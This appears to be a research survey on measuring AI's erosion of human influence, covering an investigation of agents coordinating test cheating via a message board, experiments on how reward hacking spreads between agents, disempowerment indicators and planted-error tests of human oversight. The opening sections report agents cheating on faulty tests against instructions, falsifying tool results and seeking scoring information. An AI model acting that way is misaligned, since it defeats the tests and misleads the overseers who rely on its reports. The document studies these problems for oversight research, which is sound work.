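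The same method helped show how much control any one agent had. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. It was clearly influential, but most assignments came from other agents. Whether the power was diffuse also depends on who at OpenAI knew about the board and could have shut it down. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it does not answer that question.

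#### Motive

To study motive, the investigators had a language model tag the reasons in the logs of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as looking for information about how the test was scored, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these tags in detail.

Even accurate tags would describe only the reasons agents wrote down. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. Testing this was outside the agreed scope.

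The evidence had other weaknesses. About 7% of the logs contained tool results that agents had falsified. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it may have missed more convincing ones. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, because there was so much text. These agents made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose log they were reading, which is an example of inherited blind spots. The other model, which accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, was unavailable, so nobody could run it again under different conditions.

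The logs cannot show how much the board changed the agents' behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Agents that read it may therefore have cheated more than others even if reading it had no effect.

### Controlling what agents see

Experiments can avoid this problem because the researcher decides which agents see what. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade attempts to get around the tests. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while others cheated, for example by writing code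 that returned the wrong answer the test required.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

On its own, this comparison is no better than one from good logs, because it sorts agents by what their neighbours happened to do. Anything that made cheating more common throughout a network would give its agents more cheating neighbours and also make them more likely to cheat. The comparisons in the next table are stronger because Vaid controlled the difference between the groups. The agents in each comparison were copies of the same model working on the same problems, so earlier differences in inclination could not have led some of them to the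 cheat.

| What Vaid varied | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Agents saw one accepted cheat by a teammate, or none | 96% or 44% |
| The record said that the cheat was accepted, or that an audit had reversed this | 96% or 68% |
| Honest agents in the networks stayed silent, or posted warnings | 30% or 12% after three rounds |

In the first row, 44% of agents cheated without seeing another agent do so, probably because of a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, compared with 7% in an earlier experiment without it. Like the career-gap default, the sentence looks harmless and would be easy to remove once somebody knew its effect.

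Rejecting the cheats only partly worked. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

Agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed it was acceptable. Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed the record, since written reasoning can leave out the real cause. METR had to rely on written reasoning for its findings about motive.

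The results also varied greatly between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid's experiments make it more plausible that the message board spread cheating among OpenAI's agents in July, but they cannot show how much of the cheating it caused. To measure that, someone would have to rerun the July models with and without access to a board.

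### A protocol for fieldwork with agents

When agents work in an organisation, people still set them up, approve some of their actions and take over when something goes wrong. A fieldworker can study these people alongside the agents' logs. In the hiring case, this fieldwork might go as follows.

1. *Identify the operators.* List who developed the model, who built the agent, who installed it and who writes its instructions. Collect dated copies of the instructions, memory files and default settings, and note who last changed each one.
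2. *Record the permissions.* Write down what each agent can read, change, send and spend, and who can withdraw that permission. Take this from the access settings on the day, since the logs may omit it. Include the rules on when an agent must ask a person.
3. *Secure the logs.* Before the agents start work, agree what the company will keep, and store a copy where the agents cannot alter it. Trace a random sample of messages back to their senders, and compare some of the agents' actions with an outside record, such as the company's email server. Logs that contain applicants' details also need a privacy review.
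4. *Read some logs by hand first.* Then let a model search the rest, preferably one from a different developer than the agents' own. Have a person check samples of what it flagged and what it passed over.
5. *Watch the handovers.* Sit with the recruiter when work passes between her and an agent, and note what each of them can see at that moment.
6. *Interview the supervisors.* Do this within a day or two, with the log open. Ask what they read, what they would have stopped and whether they knew how to stop it. Include managers who have the authority to switch the agent off but never look at its work.
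7. *Run the task again.* Change one instruction or permission at a time and repeat each version often enough to allow for chance variation. Use copies of old applications, with the email tools disconnected.

Handovers deserve the most time, because that is where it is easiest to lose track of who is responsible. The fieldworker could record them in a table, such as this invented one.

| Handover | What the log shows | What to find out |
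|---|---|---|
| Recruiter to agent | A one-line instruction | What did she mean by "best"? |
| Agent to second agent | Ten names, without reasons | Could the second agent open the applications? |
| Second agent to recruiter | A request to send 890 rejections, which she approved after nine seconds | What did she look at, and could she have refused some of them? |
| Recruiter to vendor | Nothing, because she telephoned | Who took the call, and could that person change the default? |

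Formally, the recruiter made the final decision about all 890 people. If she says in the interview that she never opened the list, and that the approval button covers everyone at once, her approval is weak evidence that she controlled the result. The fieldworker could then run the task again, instructing the agent to read all 900 applications. If the applicant with the career gap regularly made the final ten, the recruiter could have changed the outcome by adding one sentence to her prompt, but nothing on her screen would have shown her that the agent had stopped at 50.

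## Proposed indicators of declining human influence

Several indicators of lost human influence have appeared since 2025, but most are still proposals without data, and the figures that do exist tend to measure how much people use AI. Statisticians who wanted to know how many decisions people still make would have to add up company records, which can be misleading. When one recruiter took nine seconds to approve 890 rejections, for example, the company's records would show that a person made the decision.

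### Economic, cultural and political metrics

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate metrics for the economy, culture and the state, the three areas in which they expect gradual disempowerment.

People influence the economy largely by working and buying, so two official statistics provide a starting point for measuring that influence. In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. (The figures overlap because one divides GDP by who earns it and the other by who spends it.) But pay can also fall relative to profits for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions. And consumer spending could stay at 70% even if AI agents chose everything that households bought.

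Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category, and it would be hard to create one. Suppose a company replaces staff who earned $3 million a year with an AI service that costs $1 million a year, and its customers notice no difference. AI's contribution could be measured as the $1 million the company now pays or the $3 million in wages it no longer pays. If competition then cut the price of the service to $200,000, the first measure would fall by 80%, although AI was doing as much work as before.

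Another of their economic metrics is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Measuring it requires a rule for counting decisions. In the hiring case, the recruiter made the only decision if we count final approvals, but the agent made nearly all 900 if we count one decision per applicant.

Proposed cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content that AI mainly produces, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are. Content should be weighted by its audience. If AI made 60% of new videos but they got only 5% of viewing time, the share of viewing time would be the better measure of influence. *Spectral Signatures of Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, proposes a more mathematical measure. It uses the eigenvalues of a social network, numbers that summarise the network's structure, to estimate how varied its members' beliefs can be.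 A network with one large eigenvalue can sustain only a split into two camps, while a network with several well-separated ones can sustain many factions. Nobody has yet established that these numbers correspond to how people behave, and a drop in variety would not show that AI had caused it.

The political metrics include the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. A researcher could calculate it from sentence length and the number of cross-references in each act. But tax laws were hard to understand long before AI, and an AI could draft a short, clear law that no legislator had thought about. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's role in policymaking, courts and security forces, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. The last is closest to their concern, and probably the hardest to measure.

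They also recommend tracking how influence in one area turns into influence in another. Lobbying is one example. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* notes that people with economic interests in AI are already buying political influence for their own reasons, without AI lobbyists. Lobbying budgets would reflect this spending, but they would show some people gaining power over others rather than people losing power to AI.

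### RAND's model of who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, takes a more formal approach. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

Suppose five people decide by majority vote whom to hire. A *coalition* is any group of voters, and it is *decisive* if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Here the decisive coalitions are the 16 groups of three or more, and the minimal ones are the ten groups of exactly three.

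Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions and their composition. In standard social choice terms, the simplest ways to calculate these metrics are as follows.

- *Distribution* = decisive coalitions that include a given member ÷ all decisive coalitions. Each of the five people belongs to 11 of the 16, or 69%. If one member could decide alone, that member would belong to all the decisive coalitions and everyone else to half of them, so 50% is the score of somebody whose vote makes no difference.
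- *Size* = the number of members in the smallest minimal coalition, here three.
- *Composition* = places held by people in the minimal coalitions ÷ all places in them, here 30 out of 30.

The table shows what happens to the last two metrics when the committee changes but still decides by majority.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Size | Places held by people | Minimal coalitions with only people |
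|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 100% | 10 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 100% | 3 |
| Four people, one AI | 10 | 3 | 80% | 4 |
| Three people, two AIs | 10 | 3 | 60% | 1 |
| Two people, three AIs | 10 | 3 | 40% | 0 |

The second row shows what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. The last three rows show what they call AI enfranchisement, in which AIs gain votes. Each replacement of a person by an AI lowers people's share of places by 20 percentage points, but the number of all-human coalitions falls from ten to four, then one, then none. After the third replacement, people cannot hire anyone without an AI's vote, while the three AIs can outvote them. A metric that declines steadily, such as people's share of places, can therefore fail to show the point at which people lose the ability to decide without AIs.

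The third pathway is *agenda control*, in which AI influences which options people consider. If an agent picks ten applicants and five people vote on those ten, the vote still looks entirely human. The metrics reflect the agent's power only if researchers calculate them for particular choices and include the shortlisting. Hiring the applicant in 61st place would require the agent and three committee members, but the agent alone could keep her out. Few organisations would think to count a shortlisting program as a member of the committee, so this is probably where the metrics would most often be wrong in practice.

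Indicators based only on a committee's voting rules could overstate people's influence if AIs vote alike, because the rules don't show which members vote together. For example, on a committee of three people and two copies of one model that decides by majority vote, the copies might always agree. They would then need only one person to join them, while the people would have to be unanimous to outvote them.

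Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a system is from an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, which they associate with irreversibility. But a jury of twelve people that must be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, the whole jury, and humans still control it. The end state is worrying only when the coalition consists mainly of AIs, or of very few people, and nobody outside it can change the rules.

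#### Reversibility

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover lost influence: AIs in control would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and it could be very expensive to remove AI from so many organisations.

Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and to maintain the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to do so. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. The advice on reversibility is arguably more useful than the three metrics. If the logistics company's director could replace the three AIs with people tomorrow, the director would hold power over the hiring decisions, even though the AIs had a majority. Human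 decision-making might be harder to restore in a committee of five people who followed the software's advice, if nobody left at the company knew how to assess a planner.

Boudreaux also mentions trends that would be easier to observe: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. The *override rate* is the number of recommendations people reject divided by the number they receive. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models would affect human decision-making.

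### An index of power and a public dashboard

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes tracking how power is distributed among the groups that shape AI, starting with academia, civil society, the technology sector and government.

Kim and colleagues treat power as a relation between two parties, so they reject the idea of giving each group one absolute score. For every pair, they would record six things about the power of A over B:

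- A's *bases*, such as money, data or the authority to make laws
- the *means* by which A uses them
- the *scope*, meaning which of B's actions A can affect
- the *degree*, meaning how much A changes the probability of each action
- the cost to A of exerting influence
- the cost to B of complying

Four groups make 12 directed pairs, since government's power over technology companies differs from the companies' power over government. With six dimensions for each pair, there are at least 72 entries. Degree is the easiest dimension to define numerically, using the same kind of comparison that audits make. If a subsidy raised the chance that a university laboratory would study a company's preferred topic from 20% to 50%, the degree of influence would be 30 percentage points.

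The index has no values yet. Kim and colleagues have worked mainly on the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in an official handbook on building such indices. They recommend using the *Delphi method* to choose the indicators. In this method, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers after each round. Anonymity should make it harder for participants from large companies to dominate. The paper's preliminary analysis suggests that the technology sector is gaining power over the other three groups.

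The main difficulty in studying diffuse power is Kim and colleagues' definition, which counts influence as power only if it moves people in a direction consistent with what the influencer wants. The engineer who set the career-gap default wanted to catch incomplete forms, so the harm to people with gaps would not count. The definition also covers only relations among human actors. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes between power passing to a few actors, all actors losing power at once, and human values losing influence. The index could detect the first but might miss the second, because the disparities between the four groups might not change if they all lost influence at the same rate.

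*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard that gathers metrics of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. It presents these as signs of gradual disempowerment, which assumes that AI's influence grows at people's expense, but human influence could grow at the same time.

### Why adoption is a poor measure

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, another LessWrong post, argues that many proposed metrics fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If programmers used AI to write all their code, adoption would be 100%, but the post points out that they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and that many people would be glad of the help.

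Two recruiters who use AI for every vacancy would have identical adoption figures, even if they used it differently. One might ask it to search the 850 applications she has no time to read, and find several people she would have missed. The other might approve whatever shortlist it produces. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this problem, and list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement among their open research questions.

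*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, the recruiter who finds more good candidates has gained control, and her colleague may have lost some. The definition also makes control relative to a person and a level. New screening software might give an employer more control over hiring and applicants less control over their careers, and a national average could hide both changes. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without AI gaining any, because AI disrupts something they depend on. They cite seven existing indicators, including deception and self-preservation, but these concern model behaviour and would not detect such a loss.

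#### Other evidence

The LessWrong post suggests supplementing adoption figures with social-science studies, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular way or in a particular industry. An interviewer could ask the second recruiter whether she had ever rejected a shortlist and what would happen if she did. The post also considers four other kinds of evidence.

The first is a formal measure of power, roughly defined as how well somebody could achieve a wide range of possible goals from their present position. To measure influence, it also has to account for what people know. For example, an AI might give a person a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. If only one of 100 buttons does what the person wants, their best possible choice always succeeds, but a guess succeeds 1% of the time, so a measure based on the best choice would overstate their influence.

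People may also have less power if they cannot predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision is in a stronger position than one who types prompts and selects from the results, a process the post compares to curation. One reply contrasts this with the piano, which lets a composer do things that would be almost impossible with the voice alone. Software that edits sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it does not empower people in the same way. The reply suggests trying to formalise what makes an interface good for people, a promising idea that nobody has yet quantified.

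Self-reports are easier to collect but less trustworthy. Boudreaux warns that losing agency might feel like a relief, and people who rated conversations with Claude tended to prefer those with more disempowerment potential. Self-reports would therefore be least reliable in some of the cases that matter most.

The post's most practical suggestion is to test whether people are rubber-stamping AI decisions by sending them examples they ought to reject. This would also make override rates easier to interpret. Suppose two recruiters each override 1% of recommendations. If one catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes and the other catches 2, the first probably has a good AI and the second is hardly checking.

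Another reply accepts the test but points out that it focuses on expected failures and misses institutional incentives. A recruiter might notice a mistake and keep quiet because reporting it would make the company liable, or might report it and wait months for a response. Either way, human oversight would fail even though the recruiter had passed the test.

A third reply raises the question of whether anyone knows what empowerment means. Its examples are whether people in Iain Banks's Culture novels, who live comfortably but have no real power over the machine Minds, are empowered or are pets, and whether modern society empowers a typical person. These questions matter for measurement because an indicator of decline needs a baseline. If a recruiter would once have left someone's application unread, that person has not necessarily lost influence when software filters it out instead.

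### The missing social mechanism

Even a valid measure of human influence today would not show that its decline will continue. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios describe society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and another by Kasirzadeh in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both include only feedback loops that make the problem worse. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

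Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could redirect such a trend. People might organise against AI, and others might organise in response. Countries might adopt AI at different speeds. Individuals might grow attached to it, or resist it because they feel it threatens their freedom. Early choices might lock societies into a particular path.

Jedlička gives most attention to interpretation. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring down a sound bank by causing customers to withdraw their money. Similarly, people may react to what they expect of AI before it has done much. He calls a sudden social change of this kind a *social singularity*, and thinks the most serious disruptions could come from such reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

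The criticism is fair as far as the forecasts go. Kulveit and colleagues recommend that societies limit AI's influence and strengthen people's, but their scenario does not already include these reactions. However, opposition can fail, and Jedlička's historical comparisons, which he offers mainly as illustrations, cannot show how often it would succeed against AI. Some of his own mechanisms, particularly lock-in and attachment, could speed up disempowerment.

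A convincing indicator of declining human influence would need to show how AI reduces influence, step by step, in a specific institution. It would also need to count attempts to resist, such as strikes, boycotts, appeals and new laws, and record how many of them changed anything. If people in a city complained less about its benefits office after it adopted AI, they might have given up or they might have been satisfied. Suppose instead that similar complaints led the office to change its rules in 30% of cases before adoption and 10% afterwards, while the rate stayed at 30% in comparable cities without AI. This would be evidence that opposition had become less effective, which scenarios of gradual loss of influence predict and a count of AI users could not show.

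An indicator of declining human influence must be able to fall as well as rise, and its designers should say beforehand what result would count as evidence against disempowerment. If publishing a worrying figure led voters to demand new limits on AI and the figure then improved, critics might call the original warning a false alarm, even though the warning had caused the improvement.

### The indicators compared

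| Indicator | Data available now | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of GDP | Official statistics; about 60% in the United States | Replacement by AI from other causes of lower pay |
| Consumer spending as a share of GDP | Official statistics; about 70% in the United States | Purchases that people chose from purchases that agents chose |
| AI share of GDP | No agreed accounting category | AI's contribution from that of the people who use it |
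| Major decisions made mainly by AI | No general count; some organisations have logs | Careful approval from rubber-stamping |
| Widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Partial estimates from detection software | Work that a person directed closely from work that nobody directed |
| Complexity of legislation | Public texts of laws | AI's effect from ordinary legal drafting |
| RAND's coalition metrics | Voting rules for many bodies, but rarely a record of who set the options | Formal votes from real influence, unless the analysis includes shortlisting and voting blocs |
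| Override rate | Logs in some organisations | A more accurate AI from a less attentive person |
| AI Power Disparity Index | None yet | A loss shared by all human groups from no loss at all |
| *Tracking AI Influence* | A public collection of metrics and news | Growth in AI's influence from a decline in people's |

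## Building an indicator from fieldwork, traces and audits

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers AI drafts with planted mistakes, which can show whether they are rubber-stamping the drafts. The test cannot show why they do so, or whether people had more influence earlier in the process. To learn these things, researchers have to combine the test with fieldwork and a close look at the software's settings. This is easiest to do for one kind of decision at a time.

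### How people review an AI's advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The team had fixed the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct.

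On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time, compared with about 19% for those who saw a wrong suggestion. On the four easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even with a chatbot that was always right.

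Caseworkers reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). If staff in real offices behave like this, an override rate mostly measures how inclined they are to agree.

Other experiments have found very different error rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at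 the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a rate from one workplace may not apply in another.

People can also notice a mistake without correcting it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to score teaching videos and then showed them an AI's scores, some of which the team had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The team analysed 26 of these planted errors. The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time, but they seldom revised their own scores in either case. When the AI was wrong, leaving their scores unchanged was usually harmless, because they had scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores. A benefits clerk who starts from an AI's draft has no earlier judgement to keep, so if the clerk doubts a mistaken draft but signs it anyway,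 the mistake remains in the decision.

Human review can also improve on an AI. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared decisions by staff alone, by staff with an algorithm, and by the algorithm alone (which the researchers had to estimate). Staff who used the algorithm produced smaller disparities in whom they investigated than staff or the algorithm would have produced alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, finds no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found that the scores had no effect. Reviewers may therefore determine the outcome in one place and approve whatever the algorithm recommends in another.

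### The procedure

1. Choose one decision process that has a clear result and enough cases to count.
2. Use fieldwork to find each point where a person's judgement could change the result.
3. Use infrastructural inversion to list the defaults, categories and targets that settle the result before anyone reaches those points.
4. Define a trace that records a person's judgement at the most important point.
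5. Run an experiment to test whether that judgement changes outcomes.
6. Repeat the measurement at fixed intervals.

Polish job centres show why the second and third steps come before any counting. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted every unemployed person in Poland into one of three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could refuse the result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. A count of refusals would miss other judgements that clerks made. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that using the software required many discretionary judgements about people, which depended on how the conversation with them went.

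Scoring rules that the clerks had not chosen also limited their judgement, because the rules produced a result before a clerk could accept or refuse it. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska analysed the software's 24 questions and its scoring, which the labour ministry had kept secret until a leak and a court case. Each answer earned from 0 to 8 points, and anyone with more than 59 went into the third group, which in practice had access to hardly any employment programmes. Women automatically received one point, and people who had registered mainly to get health insurance received four.

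The trace in the fourth step can be written text instead of clicks on an override button. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, used doctors' notes. Software did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had received the AI's assessments from those of doctors who had not. Widespread copying should have made the notes distinguishable, so this is evidence against it, though subtler influence might not appear in the notes.

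### An invented case: two benefits offices

Suppose two benefits offices, North and South, use the same software to draft decisions on help with rent. Each office signs off 10,000 drafts a month, and its clerks override 2% of them. An override is a change to whether a claimant qualifies or how much they receive.

Researchers take 400 closed claims for which a panel of experienced staff agrees on the correct decision. They put a mistake into 200 of the drafts and leave the other 200 correct. Over a month, they add all 400 to each office's ordinary queue, and the software stops any resulting letters or payments. The clerks have agreed to be tested during the year but do not know when.

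The choice of planted mistakes affects the score. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 29% of two-point errors but 55% of four-point errors, so researchers need to keep the mix of large and small errors constant. They should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had created by deleting information. Some mistakes should disadvantage a particular group, since an experiment by Gaudeul, a researcher at the European Commission, found that an AI's discriminatory suggestions influenced the people overseeing it. Litvak could not say how closely the planted errors resembled those in real papers. The benefits researchers could reduce this problem by copying mistakes that claimants had exposed on appeal.

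The table shows the results. Those in the lower half depend on the assumptions that the software makes a mistake in 200 of each month's 10,000 drafts and that clerks catch real mistakes as often as planted ones.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts overridden in a month | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Planted errors caught, out of 200 | 150 (75%, plus or minus 6 points) | 20 (10%, plus or minus 4 points) |
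| Correct closed drafts changed, out of 200 | 1 | 4 |
| Real mistakes caught in a month | 150 | 20 |
| Real mistakes missed in a month | 50 | 180 |
| Correct drafts changed in a month | 50 | 180 |

Without review, all 200 planted errors would have reached the claimants. Review stopped three-quarters of them at North and a tenth at South, so North's clerks have far more influence over wrong drafts, although the override rates are identical. The researchers should also check that corrections last, because a nightly update might restore the original draft.

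Planners currently have to guess at figures like these. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food-stamp reviews, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, and also tests rates of 60% and 100%.

#### What the fieldworkers found

A fieldworker has spent six weeks in each office. North has ten clerks and South has six, so each clerk has about nine minutes per draft at North and about five at South. At North, the claimant's documents appear beside the draft. At South they open in a separate window, and according to the logs, clerks opened them for only 12% of drafts. South's clerks must also send their supervisor a written explanation of every override, and several say they stopped querying drafts after their supervisor questioned them about it.

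AlgorithmWatch similarly attributes the low number of refusals in Poland to staff lacking time and fearing repercussions from supervisors. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, groups the factors that affected oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding an AI not harm anyone's career, and that training include cases in which the AI is known to be wrong.

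South's overrides stem from an old software fault. Two years earlier, the software wrongly left student loans out of claimants' income, and a supervisor told clerks to add them by hand. The vendor has since fixed the fault, but the clerks still add the loans, which are now counted twice. Most of the 180 correct drafts that South changes each month are for students. The experiment could not have established this, because the difference between South's 4 changed drafts out of 200 and North's 1 could be due to chance.

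Nobody at South decided that clerks should miss nine mistakes in ten. The vendor designed the separate window, the regional office set the number of staff, and the supervisor wanted a record of overrides in case of complaints. South's manager could drop the written explanations and withdraw the instruction about loans. Once the researchers have reported that part of the effect, the manager is a holder of it.

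#### Repeating the test

The researchers then repeat the test every six months. If they plant 200 errors each time, North's catch rate would have to change by about 8.5 percentage points before they could be reasonably confident that the change was not due to chance. If they plant 580, a change of 5 points would be enough. They should also repeat some of the fieldwork, since South might replace its supervisor or its software between rounds.

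### How the indicator can go wrong

#### Staff perform for the metric

Staff may change their behaviour in unexpected ways when supervisors can see a new number. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each job seeker would be unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more support to people at risk of long unemployment, but they put more effort into those predicted to find work quickly, and were more likely to arrange a second meeting with them within a month.

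Arni and Körtner argue that supervisors could now see which cases were supposed to be easy, so a caseworker would get the blame if one dragged on. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not vary what supervisors could see.

If South's budget depended on its catch rate, its manager might tell clerks to look out for test cases, or to reject anything unusual. A clerk who rejected every draft would catch all the planted errors. Researchers should therefore always publish the catch rate together with the share of correct drafts that clerks changed, and should not give supervisors the scores of individual clerks.

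People may also work more carefully because they are taking part in a study. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, shadowed staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado, then ran a trial in which eight of them drafted follow-up questions on old claims. The staff used an AI tool in some weeks and not in others. All eight rated the tool as useful, but it did not detectably improve the quality of their drafts and saved an average of only four seconds. Quality reviewers also compared the drafts staff wrote without the tool during the trial with the questions the agency had originally sent. They preferred the trial drafts 56% of the time and the originals 26%.

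Magesh and colleagues suggest that taking part may have made staff more careful, that these staff had no backlog, and that they may have been unusually skilled. Putting test cases in the ordinary queue at least partly avoids the first two problems.

#### The best sites volunteer

Which staff joined the Colorado trial depended on their interest, their availability and their managers' choice. Whole offices also choose whether to take part. North would probably welcome a test, while South's manager would have good reasons to decline. If 50 of 100 offices agree and catch 70% of planted errors on average, the average for all 100, counting each office equally, could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on how the offices that refused would have performed. A national auditor with the power to choose offices at random could solve this problem. Otherwise, researchers should publish the number of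 refusals and the range of possible averages.

#### The concept drifts as models change

A new model makes different mistakes. The AI in Dong and colleagues' study overrated the visual side of teaching videos by an average of 0.67 points when it ran on one company's model, but by only 0.06 on another's. Planted errors that imitate the first model's mistakes would be a poor test of people reviewing the second model's output.

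Researchers can reuse half of the planted errors in each round and replace the rest with mistakes typical of the current model. No clerk should get the same case twice. If clerks still catch the old errors but miss the new ones, the model's mistakes have probably become harder to see. If they miss more of both, the clerks or their working conditions have probably changed.

An office can also change which decisions its clerks review. Suppose North lets the software issue 6,000 of its 10,000 decisions without a signature. Its clerks have more time for the other 4,000 and now catch 90% of the mistakes in them, up from 75%. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, the office catches only 36% of all mistakes. The indicator would show an improvement unless it also covered the decisions that nobody reviews.

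#### Local scores do not add up

North and South catch 42.5% of planted errors on average, but that figure describes neither office. An average can also move in the opposite direction from all of its parts. Suppose that a year later both offices have improved, North to 80% and South to 15%, but the government has moved work to South, which now handles four-fifths of all claims. The average weighted by claims would fall to 28%.

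A national figure would also need weights for different kinds of decision, and there is no obvious way to weigh a decision about a rent payment against one about a prison sentence. Even with agreed weights, the figure would cover only people's power to correct individual decisions. North's clerks could catch every mistake and still have no say in the benefit rules, and their catch rate does not measure claimants' influence.

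#### No baseline exists from before AI

Neither office tested its clerks before installing the software, so a 10% catch rate might be a sharp drop or no change. Decisions made without AI can also be poor. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect.

Old audits can provide a partial baseline. Quality assurance teams review a random sample of American unemployment decisions every quarter. Their past reviews could show how often decisions were wrong before an agency adopted AI, but not how often a colleague had caught a mistake in time. Asking today's clerks to work without the software is a weaker substitute. They may have lost some skill, or may try harder because they are being tested, as perhaps happened in Colorado. The best option is to test offices before and after they install the software. Where every office already uses it, researchers can measure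 change only from the first round of testing onwards.

### The ethnographers' objection

Ethnographers may object that a number leaves out the context needed to interpret it. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas of Poland the computer's result was in effect final, while elsewhere it was only part of a broader assessment. In some cases staff might adjust decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. The national rate at which clerks refused the result, just under 1%, combines all of these. It would be especially misleading in an office where clerks chose their answers to the 24 questions to get a particular result, since they would rarely need to refuse it.

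The usual reply is that qualitative work can set, check and retire a metric. Researchers set the metric by using fieldwork to work out what to count. If they had found that clerks at North and South mostly influenced decisions while entering claimants' details, they should have planted the errors at that stage instead.

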